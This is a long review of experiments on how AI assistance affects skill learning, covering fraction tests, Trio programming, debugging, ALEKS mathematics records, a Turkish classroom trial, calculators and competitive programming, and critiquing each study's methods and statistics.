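### Lost practice, a sudden change or low motivation?

Even if having AI caused the lower scores, it could have done so in several ways. The simplest is that people who used it got less practice. By the time of the test in the second experiment, the control group had worked through 11 fraction problems, while someone who asked the AI for every answer might have worked through none.

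The choice of problems made this practice especially useful. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated an earlier one exactly, and the second problem also required people to add 2/3 and 1/4. In the second experiment, the researchers also encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper. Anyone who still had their written working in front of them would have had an advantage on the test. The reading test repeated no passages, so this doesn't explain the reading result, though practice with that type of question may have helped.

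If lost practice is the cause, the AI users only missed a warm-up, and AI didn't damage their ability. Researchers could test this by adding a group that spends the same ten minutes on an unrelated task. If that group did as badly as the AI users, lost practice alone could explain the AI users' poor performance.

A second possibility is that people need time to adjust when the way they work suddenly changes. The control group also lost a side panel, but losing a few worked examples is a much smaller change than losing GPT-5. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* calls the result a "withdrawal demonstration" and compares it to what happens when a reliable reward stops. If people do need time to adjust, the gap should close as they get used to working alone, but a test of three problems is too short to show whether it does.

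Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based on motivation. They suggest that after watching an AI finish in seconds, people find their own pace frustratingly slow, and that without any struggle they never learn what they are capable of. They didn't measure either effect. They also told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so people who were annoyed at losing the chatbot could skip every problem without losing pay. Such people might try much harder in an exam or at work.

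Paying people for correct answers would help test this. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, paid for performance, though in a different task. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions without it, and could earn up to about $18 depending on their overall performance. People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who hadn't, and among people with less education, the AI users did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

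That result fits the motivation explanation but doesn't confirm it. The questions were about the same business problem, so people whose AI had found the cause could repeat what they had read. Except for the repeated problem, Liu's participants had to solve new ones. A proper test would repeat the fraction experiment and pay a random half of each group for every correct answer.

### A logic puzzle in which help costs money

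Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 participants for correct answers to puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute session in which some could ask a simulated AI for help, and finally worked alone again. The two solo periods measured their skill before and after the session. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object, with no mistakes and no explanation.

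The researchers randomly assigned people to a low or high price for help. Each correct puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during the session with help, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (about 1.5 or 2.7 cents). The low price encourages people to ask for more help. Because the groups were random, if the low-price group learned less, it couldn't be because keener people had chosen to ask less often.

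| Group | People | Average requests | Improvement (correct objects per minute) | Final time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The improvements follow the order expected if help reduces learning, but the differences are weak. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and accepted p-values up to 0.10. With ordinary two-sided tests, the p-values are about 0.14 for the difference in help requests between the two prices and about 0.20 for the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help. The price barely changed behaviour, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

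In the final session, all three groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.91). The people who had cheap help were clearly slower, but those who had expensive help were slightly faster than those who had none, so more help didn't always mean slower work. Every group improved on average, so at most, cheap help reduced how much people learned.

The researchers also combined accuracy and speed into one estimate of each person's skill, since someone can get faster by being careless. Their model describes the change in skill as:

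change = 0.67 − 0.53 × initial skill + 0.125 × solo share

Solo share is the fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person worked before asking for help, averaged over the puzzles. It is 100 percent for people who never asked. Initial skill and solo share are both standardised, so zero means average. A person with average skill and an average solo share gains 0.67, and one with the same skill but a solo share one standard deviation higher gains about 0.80. The coefficient on initial skill is negative, so people who started out worse improved more.

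The link between solo share and learning is fragile. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and the interval includes zero once the model controls for price group. The number of requests had no relation to learning. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that thinking first matters more than how often people ask. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that solo share is only associated with learning. People chose when to ask, so the result has the same weakness as Liu's comparison of hints and answers.

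The puzzle experiment doesn't contradict Liu's. People's accuracy held up in the final session, but they had a short break beforehand and earned money for correct answers, both of which should reduce any effect of a sudden change or low motivation. Revealing one object is also much less help than a complete solution from GPT-5, and with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap as small as the 6 points in Liu's second experiment.

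### Minutes later and weeks later

Liu's participants took the test as soon as they lost access to the AI, so their scores can't show a lasting effect. Someone who solves one fewer problem out of three right after losing the AI may do as well as ever the next day. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, yet they also describe their work as evidence about "deskilling" and warn that effects over months or years could be hard to reverse.

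Studies with later tests have found both positive and negative effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken straight afterwards without AI, students who could use AI for the essay task scored 63.5 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the others. A week later they were still ahead, by 53.9 to 50.0 percent.

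These results may differ from Liu's partly because the students had new material to understand. They used AI most often to explain concepts, and having it shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. Most of Liu's participants already knew how to add fractions and mainly needed practice, which an AI can't do for them. Both groups of students also spent about the same time on the task, so the AI users didn't lose study time by finishing early, unlike the ChatGPT users in Sydney.

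Contractor and Reyes also report that the benefit faded for students who had AI write for them. But this group was only roughly seven people, since about 70 percent of the students with access used AI, and 9 percent of those users had it write for them.

Other delayed tests have found drawbacks to learning with AI. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students in a chess training programme who could ask for AI help whenever they liked learned less than those given AI help in another way, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. Because both groups had AI, the chess study can't show whether either would have done better without it.

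Testing people before and after each AI session can help distinguish a temporary drop in accuracy from a lasting one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that did this. Over the four weeks, people became less accurate on new questions immediately after using AI, and their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve.

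## Learning a new programming library with AI

The fraction experiments tested a skill that most people already had, but programmers regularly have to learn new libraries (packages of ready-made code that other programs can use). In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much developers learn about an unfamiliar library while an AI helps them use it. The developers with AI did worse on a quiz afterwards than those without it, and they weren't significantly faster.

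### Fifty-two developers and Trio

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on one job while another waits, for example for a file to download. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing.

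Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Each participant earned $150 regardless of speed or score. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could. They also told participants that a quiz would follow, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the study.

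In the first pilot, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In online experiments without such checks, many participants in the "no AI" group may use AI, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups.

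### How big was the gap?

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The widely repeated "17 percent" is a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the control group's. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

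The control group had a slight head start. Six of its members had full marks on an earlier five-question check of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for people's speed in the warm-up barely changed the result, but the researchers don't report adjusting for this check. The difference probably matters little, because even if those three extra people each scored 30 points above everyone else, they would raise the control group's average by only about 3.5 points.

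The AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the control group about 25, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.391). The similar times make the quiz result easier to interpret than the one from Sydney, where the ChatGPT students finished much sooner than the others. However, the AI group spent much less of its time writing code.

The finding that AI did not clearly save time is less convincing. Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the 35-minute limit probably made the control group look faster than it was. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints, which was sensible in a study of learning Trio but removed some of the work that AI would have saved.

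Some people also used the assistant slowly. A few spent up to 11 minutes writing requests, and about half the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand. The software engineer Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that, excluding the retypers, AI users were about 25 percent faster. But this excludes people based on how they chose to work, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Retyping doesn't seem to have helped people learn, since retypers scored about the same as those who pasted the code.

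The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 14 questions were split among three types, so each type had only a handful. They left out code-writing questions, so the quiz doesn't show whether the AI users could have written a Trio program alone.

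### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
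| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three patterns averaged 69 percent, about the same as the control group, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33 percent. These averages don't establish that AI is harmless to people who ask it for explanations. Anthropic implies a causal link when it writes in its summary that how people used AI "influenced how much information they retained", but it later says that the analysis doesn't draw one.

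The later statement is correct because, as Fan points out, people chose their own pattern, just as they chose between asking for answers and hints in the fraction experiment. A developer who already understands asynchronous programming may need to ask only one or two questions about Trio. Someone who is lost may paste in one error message after another, take 31 minutes and do badly on the quiz, but might have done just as badly without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of AI as causal but the differences between patterns as only descriptive.

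The groups are also very small. The published effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. The average of two people's scores would therefore have a standard error of about 15 points, so the 86 percent at the top of the table could easily have been 65 or 70 percent with two different people.

The patterns also separate high and low scorers suspiciously well. If scores followed a bell curve with that spread, ranking all 24 people by score and splitting the list in half would give averages of about 34 and 68 percent, and the patterns produce at least as large a gap. Either the way people used AI almost completely determined their scores, or the researchers knew the scores and that affected how they grouped people. The paper doesn't say whether the people who defined the patterns had seen the scores.

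### Did errors do the teaching?

Shen and Tamkin think the control group, which worked without AI, learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two were in the control group.

Working through some of those errors taught people what the quiz tested. In asynchronous Python, calling certain functions only prepares a job, and the programmer has to add "await" to run it. Programmers who forget this get a warning that the job was "never awaited" and have to work out what that means, but people who pasted in correct code never saw the warning.

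This explanation fits the large gap on debugging questions. It also fits the results of the seven people who asked only about concepts. They made many errors, fixed them alone and still scored 65 percent. In the bug-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, five participants said their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for planted bugs.

But nobody randomly assigned the errors, and the control group differed in other ways. One AI user admitted to feeling "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual, so the control group may simply have read it more closely. Comparing people who met many errors with people who met few wouldn't isolate the effect of the errors either, because weaker programmers make more of them. A better test would give two groups the same assistant, plant the same Trio errors in its code, and let it fix the errors for only one group.

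### Does it matter at work?

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would know a month later, as Anthropic acknowledges. The gap might not fade quickly, since Bergh and Vassar found a difference in recall among programming students that was just as large after 48 hours. But a developer who kept working with Trio might catch up within days, which neither experiment tested.

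Another objection is that GPT-4o was already old when the study came out, and that many programmers now use agents, which edit the code directly. Goedecke wonders whether a stronger model would have caused the AI users fewer problems. A stronger model might have explained Trio better, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, so there was little room for better code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people would have less to do.

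*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gives that prediction some support. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent built games that met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations).

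All the students then had to add features with only the limited chatbot, and the former agent users did no worse. They were starting from better code, which seems to have made up for understanding it less. The researchers report that the agent users did worse once they adjusted for the quality of that first version, but the better first version was itself a result of having the agent. For someone who just needs the next feature, the unadjusted comparison is more relevant. (The agent ran on GPT-4.1, itself an older model, and no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with no help at all.)

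The developers may also have had no reason to learn Trio, since their jobs didn't depend on it and they could ask an AI about it next time. Goedecke argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks.

The second argument depends on how much faster people work with AI. If they learn 75 percent as much per task, as Goedecke supposes, they have to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much as people without AI. The quiz scores give the same ratio (50 ÷ 67 is about 0.75), but finishing in 23 minutes instead of 25 allows only about 9 percent more tasks. By this rough arithmetic, the AI users learned nearly a fifth less per hour. If AI had saved a quarter of the time, both groups would have learned the same amount per hour.

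Shen and Tamkin respond to the first argument by saying that someone has to check the AI's code, and that people who learn with AI may lack the debugging knowledge to do it. This is a good reason to care about the debugging questions, but the experiment didn't test whether AI users would miss a fault in real work, where they could also ask the AI to look for it. The quiz gap matters less if people rarely need to find such faults alone.

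AI assistance doesn't always produce a gap, either. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which students with ChatGPT did better on an exercise, then scored almost the same as the control group on a supervised test without AI (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations).

### Finding bugs in code you have just produced

A developer might know little about a library and still understand a particular program that uses it. The November 2026 experiment by Oertel and colleagues tested how well participants understood particular programs. The 35 participants looked for four planted bugs in the program they had written alone, four in the one they had written with a chatbot, and five in a ready-made program they had never seen.

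| Code | Time spent writing it | Time spent looking for bugs | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with a chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% |
| Never seen before | None | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

People understood the code they had produced with AI much better than code they had never seen, so prompting and checking taught them something. They understood code they had written alone better still, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.043). They had also spent ten minutes longer with the code they wrote alone, so the extra time may explain the difference, as in the Sydney experiment.

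The chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds of searching. That seems well worth it for a small program, but it might not be for larger programs that people have to revisit many times, or if a missed bug has serious consequences. Participants reported finding 59 percent of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. The test therefore measures memory of the code as well as understanding, and memory would fade over time.

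People who used more of the chatbot's code, and copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug. They chose to work that way, so this doesn't show that it slowed them down. Shen and Tamkin's six patterns have the same weakness.

Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller study, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), that found no major difference in comprehension. In that study, 21 students added a registration feature to a web shop with nearly 250 files, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. They then sketched how the system worked and answered questions about it. Those without AI averaged 0.62 out of 1, and those with it averaged 0.59.

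That result doesn't contradict Shen and Tamkin's. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from about 20 points in favour of the AI group to 26 points against it, which includes a 17-point loss. The students also had to add a login feature without outside help, but only three of the 21 managed it (two from the group without AI and one from the group with it), so the task was too hard to be a useful measure of either group.

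Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages obscure differences between three types of developer, and that the eight "AI-steered" ones understood little, scoring 0.36 on comprehension. But they used the students' sketches both to help assign the types and to calculate the comprehension score, so the group's low score partly reflects how its members were chosen. Three of the eight didn't have AI during the study. They may have depended on it elsewhere or just been beginners.

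### A bug to fix without AI

Assigning some people to explain the code is the best way to test whether explaining it protects them. Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, with 78 novices, mostly students, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing courses. One group had no AI, another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the third had the same model but had to explain how its code worked before adding it. A second AI had to accept each explanation first. If an explanation was too shallow, the second AI asked guiding questions and the participant tried again.

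After that, everyone lost the AI and had 30 minutes to fix a planted bug that made chosen courses disappear when the page reloaded.

| Group of 26 | App score | Time spent building | Failed to fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 31% |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 77% |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 min | 39% |

The people who had to explain the code kept nearly all the benefit to their apps, and far fewer of them failed to fix the bug. Shen and Tamkin's results might reflect stronger students choosing to ask for explanations, but Sankaranarayanan assigned the groups at random, which rules that out. Sankaranarayanan's study is the best evidence here that the way people use AI can change what they learn.

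However, the required explanations came close to coaching people for the test. People were asked, "How does it handle state updates?", meaning how the app keeps track of changes such as a newly chosen course. To create the bug, Sankaranarayanan removed the "await" from the code that saved a course, along with the code that undid the change if saving failed. The bug was therefore in the same process that people had been explaining. The 39 percent failure rate might have been much higher for a bug elsewhere in the app.

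People who had to explain the AI's code also spent 16 minutes longer building the app, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing them down may have helped by itself. Comparing them with a group that had to wait just as long before adding the code, but didn't have to explain it, would show how much the explanations added.

The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. That group had met only 42 percent of the app's requirements when time ran out, so its members may have had less code to search. Sankaranarayanan confirms that both AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the bug was added, but doesn't confirm this for the no-AI group.

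Nobody tested whether these novices could fix such a bug before they used AI, so the 77 percent failure rate doesn't show that they lost a skill. Six of the 26 people with unrestricted AI did fix it. They had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations while building the app, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Sankaranarayanan cites this contrast and Shen and Tamkin's conceptual-inquiry group as evidence that how people use AI determines what they learn. But both groups chose how to use it, and the six may have asked better questions because they already understood more.

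## Ten years of mathematics study records

Most experiments so far give people a chatbot for only an hour or two, so they can't show how many students use one to do ordinary homework, or what happens over several years. Surveys are a poor way to find out because students may not admit to using AI. When Rismanchian and a different team examined the coursework of 70 undergraduates, more than half of those who showed clear patterns of AI use denied it.

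Rismanchian and colleagues studied records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Their main dataset covers 3.2 million learning interactions between mid-2015 and September 2025, from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to college algebra. ALEKS added no AI help of its own after ChatGPT appeared, so any AI students used came from outside the platform. The researchers couldn't observe this use, so they inferred it from how long students took.

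### Problems that fit in a chat window

The researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is entirely text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If students use AI to skip the work, they should speed up on word problems but not on graph problems.

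The regression first gives each topic its own usual time, because some topics are harder than others. It then gives each quarter of the year its own adjustment, which absorbs anything that affected all problems at once, such as a change to the website or a weaker intake of students. What remains is whether word problems drifted away from graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022:

log time = topic's usual level + quarter's adjustment + β × quarters since ChatGPT (word problems only)

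For college students, β is −0.0284. Because the model uses logarithms, each quarter's time is e^−0.0284, or about 97.2 percent, of what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 2.8 percent. The falls compound because each applies to an already shorter time. After two quarters the time is 94.5 percent of the original, and after eleven it is 73.1 percent, a total fall of 26.9 percent. A problem that once took four minutes would then take about 2 minutes 55 seconds.

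| Students | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems stayed stable in every age group. The researchers think the effect grows with age because older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to AI. Their explanation makes sense, but the Grade 5 interval is wide enough to include a fall nearly as large as the middle school estimate.

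The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The 26.9 percent figure is the endpoint of a fitted straight line. Fitting a single step down after ChatGPT's release gives 10 percent, and fitting a curve gives 42 percent. The curve fits the college data best, but the researchers distrust it because it shows word problems getting slower at first, with times dropping below their old level only after about a year. They suspect that the curve picks up an older trend, since word problems had already been getting slower relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, by about 0.7 percent a quarter. Allowing for that trend raises the straight-line estimate to about 36 percent.

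One statistical check, which resamples whole topics, gave a p-value of 1.00 for the college and high-school results, which would normally mean no evidence of any change. The researchers say that the model left almost no variation for this method to work with, but the same data produced a fairly precise slope in the main analysis. A value of exactly 1 looks more like a technical failure than a real null result. In a different check, the researchers shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels 1,000 times and almost never got a gap as large as the real one.

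### Did everyone speed up?

A small minority of very quick attempts could produce the 27 percent fall in time per word problem, even if the typical student spends as long as before. The model averages the logarithms of the times, so very short times lower its estimate much more than they lower an ordinary average. If every attempt used to take four minutes, and one in nine dropped to 15 seconds while the rest stayed the same, the model would show a fall of about 27 percent, but the ordinary average would fall by only about 10 percent.

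According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers believe that some students who spend only seconds on word problems are lowering the averages. They could check this by publishing the share of attempts that took under, say, 30 seconds before and after ChatGPT's release.

Time on task is a rough measure of engagement. It includes minutes spent looking at a phone, and a student who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot might finish sooner and learn just as much. Rismanchian and colleagues call the pattern a sign of cognitive surrender, but a short time doesn't show whether a student scrutinised the answer. The researchers needed tests to find out whether spending less time affected learning.

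### Supervised and unsupervised tests

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it remotely and unsupervised. The researchers compared word and graph problems in the same way using 12.2 million response times from these tests.

The researchers also looked at whether answers were right. This is harder because the test chooses most questions based on a student's earlier answers, so a change in accuracy could come from a change in who sees which question. To avoid this, they used only "extra" questions, about one in 30, which ALEKS assigns independently of how the student is doing. These questions came from the second attempt at the test, after students have had a chance to practise on the platform.

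| Change on word problems after 11 quarters, relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No change (−3.0% to +3.1%) | −11.6% (−16.3% to −6.5%) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% (−44% to −2%) | +85% |

The strongest part of the study is its finding that students did not get faster under supervision. If they had become quicker at word problems, or if ALEKS had made the problems easier to read, they should have answered faster in the testing centre too. But there were no supervised homework sessions, so this comparison of tests can't directly confirm the explanation for the larger fall in study time.

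The 25 percent fall is easy to misread because it is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, not in the share of correct answers. A student who gets 80 percent of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25 percent leaves 3 to 1, or 75 percent right, a loss of 5 percentage points. FutureEd reported that scores on supervised word problems fell from about 80 to 60 percent and described this as a 25 percent reduction in odds, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60 percent, from 4 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1.

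The estimate is also uncertain. It is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. Starting from 80 percent, the interval runs from about 69 percent to just under 80, so the true loss could be serious or trivial. The p-value is 0.037 in the main analysis and 0.056 in the shuffling test, or 0.027 if the researchers shuffle labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

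### Other explanations for the lower scores

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why accuracy fell on supervised tests while rising on unsupervised ones. The rise is hard to explain any other way, since unsupervised students can ask a chatbot for the answers. But the fall could have a separate cause. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and many of the students who took these tests in 2024 and 2025 had part of their schooling during the pandemic. If they were weaker readers, they would do worse on word problems in particular, whether or not they had used ChatGPT. However, weaker readers would presumably also take longer, and response times on supervised tests didn't change.

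The study-time records and the test records also come from different groups of students, so researchers can't tell whether the students who rushed through word problems at home were the ones who later got them wrong. A student's placement score reflects years of earlier schooling as well as recent practice on ALEKS, so it doesn't measure "retention" alone.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The paper recommends more problems that are hard to answer with AI, such as interactive graphs, which ALEKS already has. But the results are also unflattering to the company, because if students paste in answers from a chatbot, ALEKS may record that they have mastered topics they don't understand and move them on too early. Outside researchers can request the data, and an independent analysis would help.

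The comparison will get harder to repeat because newer AI systems can read a screenshot of a graph, and some can operate a web page. If students already used AI for some graph problems in 2025, the researchers have underestimated its effect. A more direct approach would be for the platform to record how often students leave the page between opening a problem and answering it, which would at least distinguish students who work quickly from those who consult something else.

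### A classroom trial in Turkey

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that unrestricted AI can reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in about 50 classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned classes to practise with their textbooks and notes alone, with a GPT-4 chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and avoided giving away the answer.

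An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the chatbot's 48 percent gain in practice and 17 percent loss in the exam:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 65% | 32% |

The 17 percent loss is about 5 percentage points. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The range is wide partly because the researchers randomised classes instead of individual students. Students who had the tutor did far better than the textbook group during practice and about as well in the exam.

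Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' final grades. That answers one objection to Liu's fraction experiments, that people lost nothing by giving up. But the exam still came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what students knew a month later. Each exam question also closely resembled a practice question, which gave an advantage to anyone who had worked through the practice on their own.

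The chatbot was surprisingly bad at the work. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. (This was the autumn of 2023. If ordinary students had similar experiences with chatbots then, that could help explain why the best-fitting ALEKS curve doesn't drop for the first year.)

The chatbot's errors reveal a good deal of over-reliance. On problems it always got right, students who had it scored about 36 points higher in practice than the textbook group. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored an estimated 9 points lower than the textbook group. They seem to have copied many of the wrong answers, even though the practice was graded.

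Bastani and colleagues do not think those wrong answers also caused the poor exam scores, because the exam loss was not significantly larger on questions matched to problems where the chatbot had reasoned badly. They conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and missed the practice. That is probably right, although there was weak evidence that the chatbot's arithmetic errors made the exam loss worse.

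The tutor's instructions also contained correct solutions, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them, so its success doesn't show that hints alone protect learning. A chatbot that gave hints without that material might have misled students. The tutor didn't improve exam scores, although students who used it thought it had. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse.

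### Why calculators turned out differently

Classroom research mostly disproved similar predictions about pocket calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. Many of those studies didn't allow calculators in the final test, so the improvement didn't come only from using calculators during the test. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies and found that skills held steady or improved.

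The one exception was in fourth grade, where students of average ability without calculators were slightly better at computation than those with them. Computation is much of what students that age are meant to learn. A later British review, reported by Tes, concluded that calculators don't generally harm arithmetic but that primary pupils shouldn't use them every day. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* adds the condition that teachers also teach mental methods.

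These results are a good reason not to assume that every aid weakens the skill it assists. They are less reassuring about a student alone with a chatbot, which, unlike a calculator, can also work out which calculations to do. The calculator studies also took place in classrooms, where a teacher usually had some say in how students used the device. Of the three conditions in the study in Turkey, the tutor with teachers' hints is the closest match to the calculator studies, and it did no detectable harm either.

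Research on calculators shows that students who used them learned as much in class as students who didn't, but there is little evidence on whether they remembered it equally well later. Ellington found few studies that had measured retention. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought gains without the loss of retention they attribute to AI.

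### Competitive programmers

Averages across a platform can also hide differences between users. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming puzzles and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so the study looks for likely signs of it in each person's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. It combines these into one score for how AI-like the person's practice is.

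The study's outcome measure is each person's contest rating, which works like a chess rating and rises when they beat stronger opponents. The study separates people who had reached the finals of two elite competitions from everyone else. Those finals ban AI and are supervised, usually in person, and contestants must qualify in earlier rounds.

Among the 5,283 people who had not reached the finals, those whose practice was more AI-like after ChatGPT's release improved less. An AI-likeness score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, and the average gain was around 300 points. Among the 1,407 finalists, the difference was about 4 points and not significant. The difference between these two results was barely significant (p = 0.048).

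There was even a hint of a benefit in one of the competitions, which is for university teams. Among finalists who had started competing after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, those whose practice had become more AI-like belonged to teams that did slightly better without AI. Each standard deviation of this change in practice was associated with about an eighth of an extra problem solved, compared with an average of 4.8 problems (p = 0.055, 67 finalists).

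The study attributes this to two uses of AI that leave similar traces. Some people let AI replace practice, while others practise just as hard and use it for explanations or checks. The qualifying rounds remove most of those who let it replace practice, so among finalists AI-like practice no longer predicts slower improvement. This fits the Turkish trial, in which the effect depended on what the AI was set up to do. But finalists also have coaches and teammates, who might keep them improving however they practise.

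There is reason to doubt that the score measures AI use. People who joined Codeforces between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT was available, solved as many problems at the first attempt as later joiners did at the same stage of their careers. The study also compared recent joiners with people who had joined before 2019, and the largest difference was on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to give a correct first answer.

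In the open group, people whose practice became more AI-like over time did not gain less than others, which also makes it harder to blame AI-like practice for slower improvement. Only the level of the score predicted smaller gains, as one would expect if the score partly identified people who were going to improve slowly anyway. The result for finalists is fragile too. More of them had stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis (43 percent, compared with 34 percent of the others), and with a looser activity requirement, AI-like practice predicted significantly smaller gains for finalists as well.

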